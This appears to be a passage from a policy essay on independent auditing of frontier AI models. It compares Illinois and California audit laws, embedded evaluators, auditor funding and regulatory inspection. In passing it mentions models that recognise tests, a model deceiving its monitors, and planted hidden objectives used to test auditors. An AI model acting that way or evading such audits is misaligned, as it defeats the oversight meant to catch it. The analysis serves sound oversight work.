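Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also get the redacted copy. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, but the audit rules don't entitle officials to see the redacted text or demand the auditor's working papers. The Attorney General could presumably seek those papers in an enforcement case. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum for a first violation is about the cost of one AAL-2 audit.

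On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* describes an earlier version that would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and the upper figure equals CAISSI's entire regular budget.

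Under the other law, SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing AI risks. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain their methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing designated organizations, taking into account failings such as conflicts of interest, missing records and poor cybersecurity.

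A developer might still want such an audit because a court can treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm. Alignment isn't mentioned, so whether an audit covers it will depend on the agency's criteria and the auditor's methods.

A group called Fathom sponsored an earlier version of SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). One of Brundage's co-authors works at Fathom, so the law and their paper aren't fully independent endorsements of private auditing.

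| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody |
| Who picks the auditor? | The developer | Whoever wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
| How do auditors qualify? | "Demonstrated competence", with no licence | Designation by a state agency |
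| What do they check? | Compliance with the Act's rules on catastrophic risk | Risks of an AI system, or controls that state law requires |
| Who sees the results? | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | No rule for individual audits; the agency and Legislature get yearly reports on methods |
| Does it cover alignment? | Where misbehaviour could be catastrophic | Only if the chosen audit does |

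Illinois requires audits but doesn't license auditors. It could make developers choose from the list of auditors approved by California, which doesn't require audits itself. That list may not be ready in time, because California has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria and the first Illinois audits are due from the same day.

### Federal licences and the White House accord

The draft Great American AI Act would have put developers' auditors under closer public supervision by having CAISSI certify them. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, keeps the licensing but gives it to another official, and covers alignment much as Illinois does.

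Licensing by itself determines only which firms may do audits, but who chooses and pays the auditor matters just as much for independence. Federal licensing would also expose auditors to the kind of political pressure that CAISSI has faced. An auditor whose licence depends on government officials might hesitate to criticise a company those officials favour.

The White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, needs no new law because it is voluntary. The companies pick the auditors and presumably pay them. If a company left alignment out of its audit or kept the report to itself, the accord would give the government no legal means to object. The audits could still be useful practice for the companies that will need an audit in Illinois in 2028, particularly if the companies publish their contracts with the auditors.

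### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with continuing access. This could help more with auditing alignment than another short test would. An embedded evaluator could follow a model's real work for months, when the model has no test to recognise, and could learn about near misses and unreleased models. The Hugging Face investigators needed three visits to get nearly complete records. An embedded evaluator would have a better idea of which records existed.

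However, the evaluator depends on the company for that access. At AAL-3, which involves similarly deep access, Brundage and colleagues would require several accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the developer, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports. An evaluator whom the developer invites and can remove might have much of the same access with none of these protections. An evaluator who shares an office with the developer's staff for a year also finds it harder to report that their work is careless.

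Deeper access can reduce what the public learns, because the more secrets an evaluator sees, the more reason the developer has to control the report. OpenAI did this with the published account of the Hugging Face breach. The auditor could instead write a full report for the company's board and, where appropriate, the regulator, and a summary for the public with a statement that it is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. Outsiders still couldn't check the evidence, but the developer would no longer make the final decision about what they read.

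The contract should also fix the length of the placement in advance, bar the developer from ending it because of an unwelcome finding, and let the evaluator contact the regulator directly. Replacing the evaluator every couple of years would limit friendships with staff, but each new evaluator would have to learn where to find things.

### Who pays the auditor

Illinois and California both ban making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. This stops the most blatant abuse, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Brundage and colleagues propose a slightly more flexible rule, because so many AI experts own shares in developers. The lead auditor could not own shares in the audited company, but other team members could if they disclosed them.

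Other professions also limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be hard to apply to AI auditors. If every client paid the same fee, an auditor would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and 11 to stay below 10%, but only six companies signed the White House accord. A higher limit would weaken the rule. Auditors could instead take on clients outside frontier AI, but selling advice to the developers they audit would create a new conflict of interest.

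Insurers, large customers, or a fund run by a regulator could pay for audits instead of the developer. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, since they pay for mistakes. But that reason covers only insured losses, and a model that deceives its monitors may cost nobody any money for a long time. A public fund looks better for alignment, especially if the regulator also assigns the auditors. Fifteen audits a year at $1 million each would cost $15 million, which a levy on developers could cover. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding arrangement, because there is little evidence on which works best. They wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026, but both states' laws from that year still let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

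Auditors may also fear that a developer will sue them over a report that hurts its share price, and a small auditor might therefore refuse to examine the riskiest models. The paper suggests legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. The protection has to be narrow, because broad protection could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit should have caught.

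### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, and Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and some of the officials responsible for the aircraft didn't know. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

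Brundage and colleagues blame the crashes on excessive self-certification and deference to the company, with commercial pressure overriding safety. Stein and colleagues class aviation as an industry where public bodies are closely involved. The crashes complicate that finding by showing that the state can be involved at every step and still miss a crucial change. An AI regulator that delegates audits needs staff who understand the auditors' work, and a rule requiring developers to report late changes to both the auditor and the regulator.

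The comparison fails first because Boeing's inspectors were Boeing employees, so the case is better evidence about self-certification than about independent auditors. It also fails because the FAA had detailed written standards for aircraft, and none exist for alignment. An AI regulator would therefore find it harder to tell its auditors exactly what to check, and harder to show afterwards that they had failed.

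An AI developer's closest equivalent to Boeing's inspectors is its internal audit function, which has some independence from the teams that build products. Internal auditors can search far more records than a visitor could, get problems fixed early and keep the evidence in order for outsiders. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts shows how useful this can be. But their employer decides their pay and promotion, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Outside auditors can use internal auditors' findings as leads but shouldn't simply adopt their conclusions. In Illinois, outside auditors will have to assess the company's internal controls.

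### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debts and inflated its profits. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The board registers accounting firms, sets standards and can punish violations. Under the Act, it must inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors choose particular audits and read the working papers.

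Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with the government giving final approval to its standards. It could pay more than a government department, which would ease the hiring problem. To make capture less likely, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could share the power to appoint them.

Accounting is easier to inspect than alignment, though. Its rules are well established, and inspectors can still check last year's invoices. An AI developer may have withdrawn the model by the time an inspector arrives, as OpenAI had with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Auditors' licences or developers' duties should therefore include keeping the audited version available until the inspection is over. AI inspectors also lack the thousands of similar audits that accounting inspectors can compare. Even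 after the reforms, the public tends to believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. That misunderstanding could easily be worse for a claim that a model is aligned.

### The work a regulator has to keep

Before accrediting auditors, a regulator should test their skills as well as check their CVs. It could give applicants a model with a hidden objective, as in the auditing game described earlier, and see whether they find it. It could also include some models without one, to catch applicants who always report a problem. Licences should name the kinds of audit a firm may do. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate endorsements for alignment, cybersecurity and other specialisms, so that skill at finding security holes wouldn't qualify a firm to sign off claims about a model's aims.

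The regulator then has to repeat some of the work. Suppose private firms do 15 audits a year and two are seriously flawed. If the regulator repeats three at random, it has a 37% chance of picking at least one of the flawed ones. Repeating five raises this to 57%. It could improve the odds by choosing audits that look suspicious, but it should still pick some at random so that no auditor can assume its work won't be checked.

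The regulator can also rerun part of a single audit, but a small rerun detects only large errors. Rerunning 300 tests would probably expose a model that fails once in 100 tasks. But if the model fails once in 500 tasks, twice the limit in the scope claim, 300 tests would show no failures about 55% of the time. So the rerun mainly checks the auditor's competence and honesty.

Unlike a rerun, working papers can show which runs the auditor discarded, which transcripts people read, what access the developer refused and how the conclusions changed after the developer saw a draft. The European Commission can demand a provider's records under Article 91, but some of these papers will belong to the auditor. A licence should therefore require auditors to keep their working papers and hand them over on request.

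Finally, the regulator has to investigate when an audited model causes harm. One failure doesn't prove the audit was bad, because a model that exceeds its scope once in 2,000 tasks satisfies the narrow claim but would still exceed its scope 500 times in a million tasks. The investigators should ask whether the auditor followed its stated method, reported the limits of its tests and noticed changes that made the result out of date. If the auditor didn't, the regulator can suspend its licence and reopen its other audits. A private firm can help reconstruct what happened, but neither the original auditor nor a close competitor should decide who was at fault.
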